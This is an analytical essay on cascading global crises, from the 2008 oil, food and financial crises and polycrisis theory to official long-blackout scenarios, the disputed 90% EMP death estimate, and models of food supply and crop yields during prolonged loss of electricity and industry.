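In 2008 oil and food prices soared, and within months many of the world's largest banks were close to failing. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue in *Synchronous failure* that slow stresses had weakened the food, energy and financial systems, and that growing links between these systems turned separate problems into a joint crisis. Such a crisis can spread through prices, trade and credit, even between countries whose power grids are not connected. It could also leave too few unharmed countries to help the rest recover.

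### From slow stresses to a joint crisis

The theory starts from three long-term trends. The world economy has grown very large relative to the natural resources it uses. Goods, money and information travel between countries faster and through more connections. And farms, banks and companies around the world increasingly use the same methods and technologies.

These trends put several stresses on a system at once. A stress can build for decades with little visible effect, until the system can no longer absorb it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call that point overload:

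stress ÷ coping capacity > 1

Stresses can combine in two ways. If they add together, one large stress may be enough to cause overload. If they multiply, each is necessary, just as a malaria outbreak needs both the parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it.

The overloaded systems' problems develop mostly separately until a trigger tips the systems into crisis. The crises then worsen one another and spread rapidly through global networks, which have become so complicated that their managers cannot easily see what depends on what.

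The theory's most worrying claim is that a crisis reaching nearly every country could leave nobody to help with recovery. Past crises usually left other regions able to send money, goods and expertise. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, most of the world economy kept working. Puerto Rico and Ukraine both relied on help from outside.

### Oil, mortgages and grain

Before 2008, demand for liquid fuels grew by 1–2% a year while old oil fields declined and new oil took more energy to extract. The market had little spare supply. Meanwhile, cheap credit and light regulation encouraged banks to bundle risky mortgages into securities that few buyers understood. The two systems affected each other, because cheap credit drove economic growth that used more oil, and cheap oil had helped companies build worldwide supply chains.

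Between January and June 2008 the price of oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that the global crisis may have begun in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many homeowners had little money and long drives to work. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June, more of them defaulted on their mortgages, and securities based on those mortgages lost value. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks could not tell which other banks were sound and stopped dealing with one another. World trade collapsed, and every major economic region began to shrink.

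Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Demand was rising, little good farmland remained unused, and extra fertilizer and machinery were adding less to harvests. Expensive oil made farming more costly and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. Because grain stocks were low, a long drought in Australia had an unusually large effect on prices. Brazil, India and Vietnam then banned exports, which pushed prices up further, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

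The evidence for these links varies in strength.

| Proposed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Expensive oil raised food prices | Measured in several studies |
| Export bans raised grain prices | Supported by research on trade policy |
| Speculation raised food prices | Disputed, with some studies finding a strong effect and others little |
| Expensive petrol caused mortgage defaults | Partly measured, but the timing is doubtful |
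| The banking crisis cut trade and the demand for oil | Measured |
| Links between the systems made their crises coincide | Inferred |

Homer-Dixon and colleagues base their account of mortgages on the economist James Hamilton, who found that foreclosures rose with distance from city centres. House prices in several cities also fell most where commutes were longest. But those price falls came in 2007, before petrol reached $4 a gallon. American mortgage lenders were already failing that year, and the investment bank Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008. Expensive oil therefore probably worsened a financial crisis that had already begun.

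The theory's central claim is that links between the systems synchronized their crises, but the paper offers this only as a proposal. The events of 2008 cannot test the claim independently, because they are among the cases its authors used to develop it.

### What ended the crises

Homer-Dixon and colleagues credit the end of the financial crisis to the largest coordinated central-bank intervention in history and the nationalization of failing banks and companies. The rescue came just in time for some banks. In October 2008 the chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland told Britain's finance minister that the bank would run out of money within hours.

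International connections helped spread the financial crisis, but they also helped with the rescue. The US central bank lent dollars to central banks abroad, which passed them on to their own commercial banks. "Synchronous Failure" acknowledges that connections can help with repairs but puts more weight on how they spread damage and overload managers. It pays less attention to how quickly governments can increase their capacity to cope during an emergency.

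One crisis also relieved another. As the recession reduced demand, the price of oil fell by nearly $100 a barrel in three months, which made farming cheaper. Farmers had already responded to high food prices, and the main wheat and maize exporters produced 25–30% more the following year. But Russia banned grain exports after a drought in 2010, and by spring 2011 food prices were 20% above their 2008 level. High food prices probably helped set off that winter's uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa.

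The financial rescue of 2008 is only a partial guide to recovering from infrastructure failures. Central banks can create money within hours, but nobody can produce grain or large transformers that fast.

### When a failure uses up the means of repair

A simulation in Helbing (2013), *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, shows how a network can lose the ability to repair itself. It contains 2,500 components, most of them linked to four neighbours and a few also linked to somewhere distant. In each time step, a failed component has an 8% chance of knocking out each neighbour and, if the network can afford the repair, a 40% chance of recovering. It therefore stays broken for 2.5 steps on average and knocks out at most this many neighbours:

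4 × 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.8

Because each failure causes fewer than one more, failures tend to die out. Long-distance links push the number up.

Repairs cost money, however. Each one costs 80 units, and each working component earns one unit per step. If x components have failed, income covers the repairs only while:

80 × 0.4 × x ≤ 2,500 − x

This holds up to about 75 failed components, or 3% of the network. Beyond that, the network must draw on its savings, and once those run out, failures spread explosively.

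The 3% threshold depends on invented costs, and the simulated network has no outside lender. But real power grids and water systems can also run out of the fuel, parts and staff they need for repairs.

Helbing recommends stopping cascades while they are small, building in weak points designed to break, like fuses, and slowing down systems that move too fast to control. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows the value of slowing down. Nearly $1 trillion in American share value disappeared within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses that day.

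### Shared suppliers and lost fallbacks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humanity might one day invent a single technology that destroys civilization by default. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that no such invention is necessary, because many useful technologies could together make society too fragile. If a system needs all of its n components, and each has an independent chance F of failing, then:

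chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F)^n

With 100 components and a 1% chance of failure for each, the system has a 63% chance of failing. An independent backup for every component would cut that to about 1%. If each backup shared its component's flaw, the figure would still be 63%.

Manheim thinks fragility would lead to collapse only if three conditions hold. People must be unable to return to simpler methods, failures must be rare enough for systems to become very complex before one happens, and many systems must depend on one another or on the same component.

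The evidence for shared dependence is good. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had closed. Manheim cites research in which 12–13% of companies' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. Shared dependence becomes dangerous when there is no substitute, but a carmaker short of one pigment can sell cars in other colours.

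The loss of fallbacks is harder to measure. Manheim gives the example of a farm where irrigation depends on remote servers and the workers who knew the old methods have left. He acknowledges computer networks as a counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But moderate spending on reliability makes failures rarer, which may allow systems to become more complex before anyone discovers a serious weakness.

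### What happened from 2020 to 2022

The pandemic and the war in Ukraine tested the theory, and some of what followed fits it well. The virus spread through air travel, and governments closed borders and businesses almost simultaneously. A shortage of computer chips then held up car production. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the prices of gas, fertilizer and grain together, and India banned wheat exports, as it had restricted rice exports in the earlier food crisis.

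*General Equilibrium Amplification and Crisis Vulnerability* (2025) measured how closely 38 global banks moved together, on a scale where 1 means perfect correlation. The average rose from a normal 0.30–0.40 to more than 0.70 during the first months of the pandemic. It had risen more gradually in 2008, as losses on mortgages came to light. The jump in 2020 reflects one shock hitting every bank at once, so it is closer to a common-mode failure than to a cascade from bank to bank.

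But electricity, water, communications and payments kept working in most countries, and connections between countries again helped. Scientists and companies in several countries developed vaccines within a year. European countries used less gas and replaced much of their Russian supply with shipments from elsewhere. However, they outbid poorer buyers such as Pakistan, which then suffered longer power cuts.

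Sri Lanka came closest to the joint failure that the theory describes. In 2022 it ran out of foreign currency and could not import enough fuel, medicine or food. Power cuts lasted up to 13 hours a day, and crowds drove the president from office. Because these failures were confined to one country, others could still help. Credit from India and later a loan from the International Monetary Fund helped Sri Lanka recover.

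| Crisis | People affected | Duration | Services lost | Deaths | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | People in every major economic region | Several months at its worst | Bank lending and part of world trade | No agreed count | Central-bank lending and government rescues |
| Food crisis, 2006–08 | Tens of millions, mostly poor | About two years | Affordable food | Unknown | Larger harvests and cheaper oil |
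| Pandemic and supply shocks, 2020–22 | Almost everyone | About three years | Travel, schooling, routine medical care and some goods | About 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 | Vaccines, immunity, public spending and new suppliers |

The World Health Organization's estimated death toll mostly reflects deaths from the disease itself. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) suggest the death of 10% of humanity as a rough marker for a global catastrophe. That is about 800 million people, more than 50 times the toll from the disease. They point out that research on linked crises usually concerns much smaller disasters. They also argue that the risk depends on how vulnerable society is as well as on what strikes it, so knowing the technical fault alone is of little help in estimating how many people would die.

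### Is the theory precise enough to be wrong?

For 2008, the answer is mostly no. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that overload can be tested only if researchers measure stress and coping capacity separately, but they do not do this for their own cases. Without those measurements, the main sign that a system was overloaded is that it broke down. Their account of oil is similarly flexible. It attributes the high price of 2008 to scarcity and treats the halving of the price in 2014–15 as part of the same unstable adjustment.

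Homer-Dixon later helped develop the theory under the name "polycrisis". Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, identify three ways crises can connect: they may share a stress, one may set off the next, or they may make each other worse. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) emphasizes that crises must interact to form a polycrisis. Unrelated outages, such as those of November 2026, would not qualify, however close together they occurred.

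That definition excludes some cases, but researchers still have to show that the crises interacted. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025) took a first step in *Dynamics of the polycrisis* by tracing sudden shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. Shocks became more likely to coincide between 1970 and 2000, as the theory would predict, but the trend was not uniform over the whole period.

The conditions that would refute Manheim's hypothesis are clearer. It would fail if, for example, engineers became able to find hidden weaknesses easily, or if new technologies in every critical field made systems sturdier. But it predicts collapse only if development continues indefinitely, so no number of years without a collapse could disprove it.

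### How a digital failure could start one

In this theory, a digital failure would be a trigger, whether it began with a faulty update or with AI agents acting across several sectors. Its effects would depend on the condition of the systems it struck. According to the Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre, food production is already under stress because it relies on a few species, long trade routes and concentrated corporate ownership.

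Suppose a fault stopped freight and port software in many countries during a year of poor harvests. If engineers restored the software within a week, existing stocks would cover most of the shortfall. If it stayed down for months, importing countries would run short of food and fuel, exporting countries might ban exports, and power stations would run out of fuel, leaving repair crews without the electricity they needed. Even then, falling demand could relieve some shortages, as it did for oil in 2008, and staff could move some cargo using paper and telephones. A synchronous failure would happen only if shortages grew faster than people could find substitutes.

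To reach civilization scale, a cascade of infrastructure failures would also have to disable or overwhelm the institutions that normally organize a rescue. In 2008 central banks could send money around the world because the payment networks still worked. If a digital failure took down those networks, central banks would still have money to lend but could not deliver it quickly.

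## Official blackout scenarios: from Germany's two-week study to GridEx

Few governments have dealt with a two-week blackout across a large region, so most have to rely on imagined scenarios to plan for one. A 2010 study for the German parliament concluded that such a blackout would bring society close to collapse. Later American and British scenarios and GridEx, a series of North American exercises, are less bleak, partly because they focus on preparation and recovery. Real outages of similar length have caused less harm than the German study predicted, but in each case help came from places that still had power.

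### The German scenario day by day

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, asked its Office of Technology Assessment what a long blackout would do and whether the country's disaster services could cope. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) assumed a blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. They listed technical faults, human error, terrorism, epidemics and extreme weather as possible causes, without choosing one.

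Most telephones fail first. Landline handsets and home connections stop working at once, and the local exchanges fail soon after. Callers overload the mobile masts within minutes, or the masts' short-lived backup power runs out. Electric trains stop with passengers on board, traffic jams block road junctions, and most filling stations close. Many waterworks have enough backup power and stored water for only a few hours. After that, only places downhill from a source still get water, and they get less than usual.

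After 24 hours, hospitals are running on generators at reduced capacity. Most pharmacies and doctors' surgeries have closed, and some dialysis centres and nursing homes have to evacuate. Generators on livestock farms usually run out of fuel at about this time, and many animals then die within hours in buildings that hold thousands of pigs or chickens.

Over the next few days shops sell out of food. Warehouses hold large stocks, but most of the food is frozen and few warehouses have backup power for more than two days. Banks can still settle payments with one another, but customers cannot reach their banks and cash machines do not work. Toilets block, and sewage escapes where the pumps have no generators. House fires become more likely as people cook and light their homes without electricity, and firefighters have less water to put them out.

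By the end of the first week the health system breaks down. Hospitals have taken in patients from services that closed, and insulin, blood and dialysis fluid are running short. Petermann and colleagues expect that many people will have died by this point, and that medical care will stop unless staff and supplies arrive from outside. Prisons have fuel for only a few days and may have to move inmates with no working telephones and too few guards.

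Petermann and colleagues are more cautious about public order. They expect some people to become reckless or violent, partly because they cannot pay for food, and others to help their neighbours. They largely question the common belief that the public would panic or turn antisocial, but they conclude that the state could no longer meet its duty to protect its citizens' lives.

### What the prediction of near-collapse rests on

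The study's summary is inconsistent about how bad the blackout would be. The introduction says it would be nearly impossible to prevent all of society from collapsing. A later passage says the consequences "would come close to being a catastrophe". The conclusion predicts a national catastrophe that help from inside and outside the region could lessen but not control.

Much of this follows from the assumed length of the blackout. The scenario sets the restoration time at 14 days, or 336 hours, instead of estimating how quickly engineers could restart the grid. A food warehouse with 48 hours of backup power is then without electricity for:

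336 − 48 = 288 hours

Every service with a few hours or days of backup power fails once its generator runs out of fuel, so the prediction depends mainly on whether more fuel would arrive.

Germany had plenty of fuel. The law requires large oil reserves, and most petrol and diesel is stored above ground, so tankers can fill up by gravity. Traffic on the main highways would also be less affected than traffic in the cities. A rough calculation suggests that hospitals, at least, would not need an impossible number of deliveries. Suppose the region has 500 hospitals and each burns 6,000 litres of diesel a day:

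500 × 6,000 = 3,000,000 litres a day

That would fill 100 tankers of 30,000 litres each. Waterworks, phone masts and emergency vehicles would need more, but Germany has thousands of tankers.

Petermann and colleagues doubt that officials could organize the deliveries. Officials would have to find out which generators were running low on fuel, agree on priorities across several states and reach the drivers, all without working telephones. Responsibility was also scattered. At least 11 laws and ten sets of administrative rules governed disaster management in health care alone, and Germany had 5,200 water suppliers.

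The authorities' communications would not last long either. Federal government networks had backup power for two or three days. The emergency services were moving to a digital radio network whose base stations had two hours of battery power, compared with four to eight hours for the old analogue relay stations. The army's radios were not directly compatible with the digital network, which would probably have failed before the army arrived.

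These are good reasons to expect late and misdirected deliveries, but they do not show that deliveries would fail across the whole region for two weeks. Experts reached that conclusion by judgement, after tracing which services depend on which. The project's web page, *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag), describes the available literature and data as very scattered and incomplete. Petermann and colleagues also acknowledge many uncertainties about telecommunications and note that researchers had hardly modelled how a long blackout would affect water supply.

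The summary does not estimate the number of deaths, and its prediction of the cost is implausible. The predicted damage is several orders of magnitude greater than in earlier blackouts, some of which cost several billion dollars. Three orders of magnitude would mean several trillion dollars, about as much as the German economy produced in a year.

### American and British scenarios

In May 2018 the US National Security Council asked the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), senior executives who advise the president, how to reduce the risks of a catastrophic power outage. NIAC's *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018) calls for new, large-scale ways to prepare for one. Americans should be ready for up to six months without electricity, transport, fuel, money and health care, according to the Washington Examiner's *Start prepping! Electric grid ‘prime target’ of terrorists,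 ‘profound threat,’ says council* (2018). EUCI's *U.S. grid unprepared for a catastrophic power outage, says federal infrastructure panel* (2018) reports that the council expected such an outage to overwhelm existing plans.

The council's main concern was mutual aid, in which power companies lend one another repair crews. According to a draft of the report quoted in The Western Journal's *Homeland Security Report*, companies would run out of crews and equipment to lend if tens of millions of people lost power across several regions. Puerto Rico could get crews from the mainland because the grid there was undamaged, but in a multi-region outage, companies that normally send crews would need them at home.

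Britain's scenario is shorter. The 2023 edition of its National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious risks to the country, included a total failure of the national electricity grid. Professional Security reports that the scenario involved deaths and the loss of water, sewage, fuel, gas and telecommunications, and that restoration could take up to seven days. Britain's grid operator now has a legal target of restoring power within five days.

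The table compares these scenarios with GridEx, which the North American grid reliability body, NERC, runs every two years.

| | Germany, 2010 | United States, 2018 | Great Britain, 2023 | GridEx, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Not specified | Natural disaster, cyber-physical attack, electromagnetic event, or a combination | Cyberattack, among other possible causes | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks |
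| Extent | Several states | Several regions and tens of millions of people | The whole of Great Britain | Sites across North America |
| Duration | At least two weeks | Up to six months | Up to seven days | More than a week in 2023 |
| Outside help | Army, other states and European partners, but not enough | Crews from other power companies, until exhausted | Restart from power stations within Great Britain | Governments and other industries |
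| Harm described | Many deaths | Loss of fuel, money and health care | Deaths and widespread loss of services | Destroyed equipment and fuel shortages |
| Where it stops | Supplies have broken down | Advice on how to prepare | Power is back | Recovery is under way |

Only Britain's register gives a probability. The 2023 edition put the chance of a total grid failure at 1–5%, according to The Record, which also quotes it as noting that Great Britain had never lost power nationwide. The register assesses accidents over five years. If that chance stayed the same, the probability of at least one total failure in 30 years, or six such periods, would be between:

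1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6% and 1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

The UK government published the current register in July 2026. Its introduction for new readers, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), still describes a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, the highest of five impact grades. A pandemic caused by an unknown disease has the same impact grade and a probability of 5–25%, which the guide labels high. The new register also takes account of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

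Other governments are still working on their plans. In January 2025, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued its *Power Outage Incident Annex*, a plan for long outages. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Blackout prevention in Austria* describes a study that Austria's parliament commissioned on how to keep essential supplies going and restore power quickly once the country has switched to renewable energy.

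### Restoring a grid without telephones or fuel

The 2023 GridEx exercise combined attacks on the grid with attacks on the repair effort. In the scenario in ASIS International's *GridEx planning* (2024), attackers detonated a vehicle bomb at a telecommunications site after the public had begun pressing for recovery. False information spread on social media, and protesters harassed repair workers. Explosions then damaged spare equipment at storage and staging areas. The organizers moved the scenario forward by a week, and participants discussed how shortages of diesel and supplies from abroad could delay restoration further.

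The scenario plausibly describes how repair could stall. Crews need a spare to replace a destroyed transformer, diesel to deliver it, and communications to agree where it should go. But the exercise jumped ahead a week, skipping the period when, according to the German study, food and medical care would fail. Participants could therefore discuss recovery without working out how their staff had eaten, travelled to work or looked after their families.

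More than 370 organizations took part in the latest exercise, GridEx VIII, in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek, up from about 250 in 2023. The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state, including drone attacks on a nuclear power station's switchyard and a transformer station. NERC released its report on 2 March 2026. Utility Dive reports that participants were unsure which laws applied to drones. Power companies can track a drone but are reluctant to stop it in flight, because US law treats it like any other aircraft. NERC recommended that governments clarify which technologies these companies may use and what help they can expect.

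An exercise can easily reveal unclear legal powers. It is much less able to show how long a restart would take without telephones, because people at desks do not have to start a generator or find an open road. The Iberian blackout is better evidence on that point, since failed voice communications slowed the restart but did not stop it. However, Spain had power again within a day, so it did not have to restart its grid after a week of failed fuel deliveries.

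### What the methods leave out

Studies based on dependencies can overstate the effects of a failure, because experts can list what needs electricity more easily than they can predict how people will improvise. They can also miss important effects. The 2026 British guide raised its impact rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. Similarly, the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, concludes in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) that the government does not yet have a good understanding of the full range of cascading effects from solar storms.

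Exercises have the opposite bias. Organizers want participants to practise their plans, so the scenario has to leave them something useful to do. New Zealand's Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2026 report* (2026) states that the aim of a simulated solar storm was to "confirm, and build trust and confidence in" the industry's ability to manage a major event. Small American power companies can use a short version of GridEx and include only the simulated events most relevant to them, according to the Midwest Reliability Organization's *GridEx VIII New Tools, More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility*. This is sensible training, but completing it does not show that a company would survive a real attack.

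Britain's register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have deliberately excluded highly unlikely extremes. This helps them decide how much to spend on preparation, but it would also exclude a civilization-scale failure.

The register also contains 87 standalone risks. Any two of them could happen together, which gives this many possible pairs:

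87 × 86 ÷ 2 = 3,741

Because nobody could write a plan for every pair of risks, the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. It also advises organizations to check whether their plans would work if power and water failed together. This approach could help in a disaster nobody had predicted, but it works less well when emergencies compete for the same generators and crews.

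These documents say little about AI. The British guide says that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and it classes AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that can make sudden emergencies worse. It also lists a new risk of "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024. But its short account of a national power outage does not address whether engineers could restart the grid if the software they rely on also failed. The grid operator assesses that risk separately.

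Attacks may also receive too much attention compared with ordinary shortages. NERC's chief executive told Congress in March 2026 that North America faced more frequent and more serious long disruptions, and that the central problem was demand for electricity growing faster than supply (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026).

### The German forecast against real blackouts

Two winter outages are a fair comparison for the German study. In November 2005 heavy snow and wind brought down pylons in the Münsterland, a mostly rural part of north-western Germany. In January 1998 an ice storm destroyed power lines across eastern Canada, with the worst damage in Quebec. The repair times for the Münsterland come from *How prepared are major German cities for a blackout*, by the German research centre emergenCITY.

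| | Münsterland, 2005 | Eastern Canada, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 250,000, of whom 20,000 waited longest | More than 4 million |
| Duration | Up to five days | Up to nearly five weeks |
| Services lost | Electricity and heating | Electricity, heating and, in places, water and transport |
| Deaths | None widely reported | About 35 |
| What ended it | Repairs, with help from other regions | Rebuilt lines, with help from soldiers and outside crews |

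The Canadian outage is the harder test because of its size and the cold. Montreal came within hours of losing its water supply when its treatment plants lost power, much as the German study would predict. But engineers quickly reconnected the plants, and the government opened shelters, deployed about 16,000 soldiers and never lost control. Many households got their power back within days, so the region was not entirely without electricity for those five weeks.

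Real events support the German forecast for the first day or two. In Spain in 2025, trains stopped, telephones failed and most cash machines shut down, but banks kept settling payments with one another. The 2019 blackout in Maracaibo supports the warning about payments and public order, since looting began there after about three days.

The forecast is less convincing after that, because it underestimates how much people can repair while the power is still off. Petermann and colleagues thought it would be practically impossible to restore telephone service across the region. In Puerto Rico, the average home went 84 days without electricity but only 41 without mobile coverage.

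Puerto Rico also provides a rough estimate of the deaths that the German study did not count. Its excess deaths averaged about 0.8 per 100,000 people for each day without power. If the German blackout affected 20 million people, or 200 groups of 100,000, the same rate over two weeks would give:

0.8 × 200 × 14 ≈ 2,200 deaths

About 8,000 to 9,000 people in such a population would normally die in two weeks, so the blackout would raise deaths by about a quarter. That would be a national disaster but far from a collapse. The estimate could be too high, because Puerto Rico's figure includes deaths from the hurricane itself. It would be much too low if hospitals ran out of fuel and medicine after a week. That did not happen across Puerto Rico because ships and aircraft kept bringing supplies.

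The number of people who need help may matter more than how long a blackout lasts. Puerto Rico had 3.3 million people and could draw on a mainland with a hundred times that population. A blackout across several German states could leave a quarter of the country dependent on the rest, and outside crews would have to supply many more hospitals at once. The blackouts in Quebec and Puerto Rico do not show whether outside help would work on that scale.

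## A year without electricity: estimates of famine and death

No industrial country has gone a year without electricity, so estimates of how many people would die come from models and expert opinion. The most alarming estimate is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. That figure entered the debate through a novel, and no published calculation supports it. Researchers have since modelled how people would grow and deliver food during a very long outage, and they find that a year-long outage across most of the United States could cause a famine, but one lasting weeks or months would not necessarily do so.

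### The source of the 90% estimate

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which can damage electronics and power equipment over a huge area without directly harming people. William Graham, chairman of the commission the US Congress set up to study this threat, testified about it on 10 July 2008.

The House Armed Services Committee transcript *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009) shows how the estimate arose. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans die within a year of such an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He reasoned that 30 million people would survive, which was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

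Others later repeated the figure without mentioning the novel. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told Congress in *Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014) that a nuclear pulse or solar storm "could kill 9 of 10 Americans". According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that the commission's 2008 report contained two estimates of the share of people who would die, two-thirds and 90%. But Frankel, Scouras and De Simone, in *Assessing the Risk of Catastrophic Cyber Attack* (2015), deny that the commission ever concluded that two-thirds would die. Frankel had been the commission's executive director and Scouras a staff member.

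*North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* (Graham and Pry, 2017) cites the exchange with Bartlett as its source for the 90% figure. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (Weiss and Weiss, 2019), an academic review, found no published model behind the figure. Another commission member, Lowell Wood, told Congress that deaths would run into "the tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more" (*Millions of Americans Could Die*, The National Interest), and compared the country's resources after a year to those of the 1880s.

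Graham's 30 million is close to the population of the United States in 1860. The land could have fed more people then, since Americans were still settling new farmland and exporting grain, and by 1880 the population was 50 million. But Americans of that time had working horses, hand tools and farming skills that few people have today.

Real outages suggest a far lower toll, as long as supplies keep arriving. Puerto Rico had about 0.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people for each day without power in 2017. Among 340 million Americans, or 3,400 groups of 100,000, the same rate for a year would give:

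0.8 × 3,400 × 365 ≈ 990,000 deaths

Graham's answer implied about 270 million deaths. Supplies kept reaching Puerto Rico, so the figure of one million is closer to a minimum than a forecast. Most of the difference between the two figures depends on whether deliveries would continue.

### How much would a nuclear pulse destroy?

Two parts of the pulse are especially damaging. E1 arrives almost instantly and can put thousands of volts across electronics designed for three or four. E3 is slower and drives large currents through long power lines into the transformers at their ends. The pulse reaches everywhere within sight of the explosion. For an explosion 400 kilometres above Nebraska, that would include the whole mainland United States, though the pulse would be much weaker at the edges.

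The commission exposed several industrial control systems to a simulated pulse, and all of them failed. Its tests on modern vehicles found only minor damage at 50,000 volts per metre, according to Weiss and Weiss. Bartlett suggested at the hearing that people would have to walk unless they owned a very old car, and Graham called his description accurate. Bartlett was imagining an advanced weapon that produced 200,000 volts per metre, which the tests did not cover. Food deliveries would depend on lorries still running.

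The commission also tried to estimate the economic damage by giving similar attack scenarios to two teams of modellers. Their results differed almost tenfold, and Frankel and colleagues report that nobody ever found out why. The commission declined to estimate how likely an attack was. It concluded that the damage could be catastrophic but did not predict that it would be.

The power industry's reply came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members generate and deliver 90% of American electricity. EPRI (2017) found that the late part of a single pulse would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of overheating. After three years of laboratory tests and modelling, EPRI (2019) concluded that a pulse could black out a region but not the whole country, with minimal damage to large transformers. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large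 blackouts if companies had protected their equipment against E1.

That condition matters because many companies had not installed such protection. Critics also thought the attack EPRI modeled was too mild. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) objects that EPRI assumed a single weapon and left out data from Soviet tests over Kazakhstan that implied a stronger E3. EPRI had studied only the transmission grid, though one of its own experts, Randy Horton, warned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything".

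Graham and Pry cite a severe estimate in which about 365 large transformers are damaged and 40% of Americans lose power for four to ten years. The other 60% would still have electricity and could grow food, take in refugees and make repairs, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with the death of nine Americans in ten.

### A model of food supply in a blackout

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, made a first attempt to calculate how food supply worsens as an outage goes on. They linked food to five things it depends on: electricity, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and human labour. This type of model, called system dynamics, follows stocks and the flows that fill or empty them. For a shop, the basic step is:

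food tomorrow = food today + deliveries − sales

Deliveries depend on other systems, so a shortage of diesel or workers leaves shops with less food even if warehouses have generators.

The team tested the model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and reports that it had predictive validity. The first and longest blackout began on 7 March and led to the looting in Maracaibo. Other large blackouts followed later that month and in April and July.

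Venezuela's blackouts are a useful test because the whole country lost power and, with it, much of its transport and communications. But they lasted only days, so they don't show what happens after months, when spare parts run out and workers become ill or leave. Venezuela was also already short of food and fuel, so its people and companies may have reacted differently from those in a rich country.

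Blouin and colleagues then modelled two disasters in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, which recovers within a few weeks or months. People eat much less than usual, but there are still enough calories for everyone if the country shares its food fairly. In the second, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion cuts power to most of the mainland for a year, and the country could fall into famine.

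The difference comes largely from the assumed length of each outage. The model therefore does not show that an outage caused by a cyberattack would end within months or that one caused by a nuclear pulse would last a year. It also assumes that food would be distributed fairly, which would be difficult. Officials would need to ration food, know where it was and protect deliveries while short of fuel and communications. If they failed, the poorest people could starve even in the shorter outage.

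### Harvests without industry

An outage that lasted past the next planting season would also reduce food production. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated the losses of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat if industry stopped worldwide. These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat.

The team compared yields around the world with the fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery farms used, allowing for differences in climate and soil. It then reduced these inputs to match two stages of a disaster. In the first year, farmers have fuel but no electric irrigation pumps, and fertilizer comes only from existing stocks. From the second year, they have no fuel, artificial fertilizer or pesticides.

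| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

A shortage of fertilizer explains much of the first-year loss. Farmers would normally use about 118.8 million tonnes of nitrogen, but the team assumed stocks of only 14.5 million tonnes, or 12% of that. Soybeans do better at first because they can take nitrogen from the air. Fuel lasts longer than fertilizer, since farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year and the world has an estimated 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage above ground. The team assumes petrol is left for transport, but most heavy lorries also run on diesel, so farms would have to share the diesel with them.

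In later years the remaining nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle. The model allows one animal for every five hectares, and each produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year:

40 ÷ 5 = 8 kilograms per hectare

Regions that depend most on agricultural inputs, such as those American maize farmers apply, lose the most. Average yields in North America fall by almost 48% in later years, compared with about 26% in Africa over both stages.

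These estimates probably leave out some of the damage. The model predicts yield per hectare but not how many hectares people could plant and harvest without machines. It counts cattle as replacements for tractors, although few modern cattle have ever pulled a plough. It also omits improved seed varieties because no suitable worldwide data exist. Because the model compares different farms, it may also attribute yield differences to the wrong causes. For example, it predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, probably because rice farmers who use few pesticides differ in other ways.

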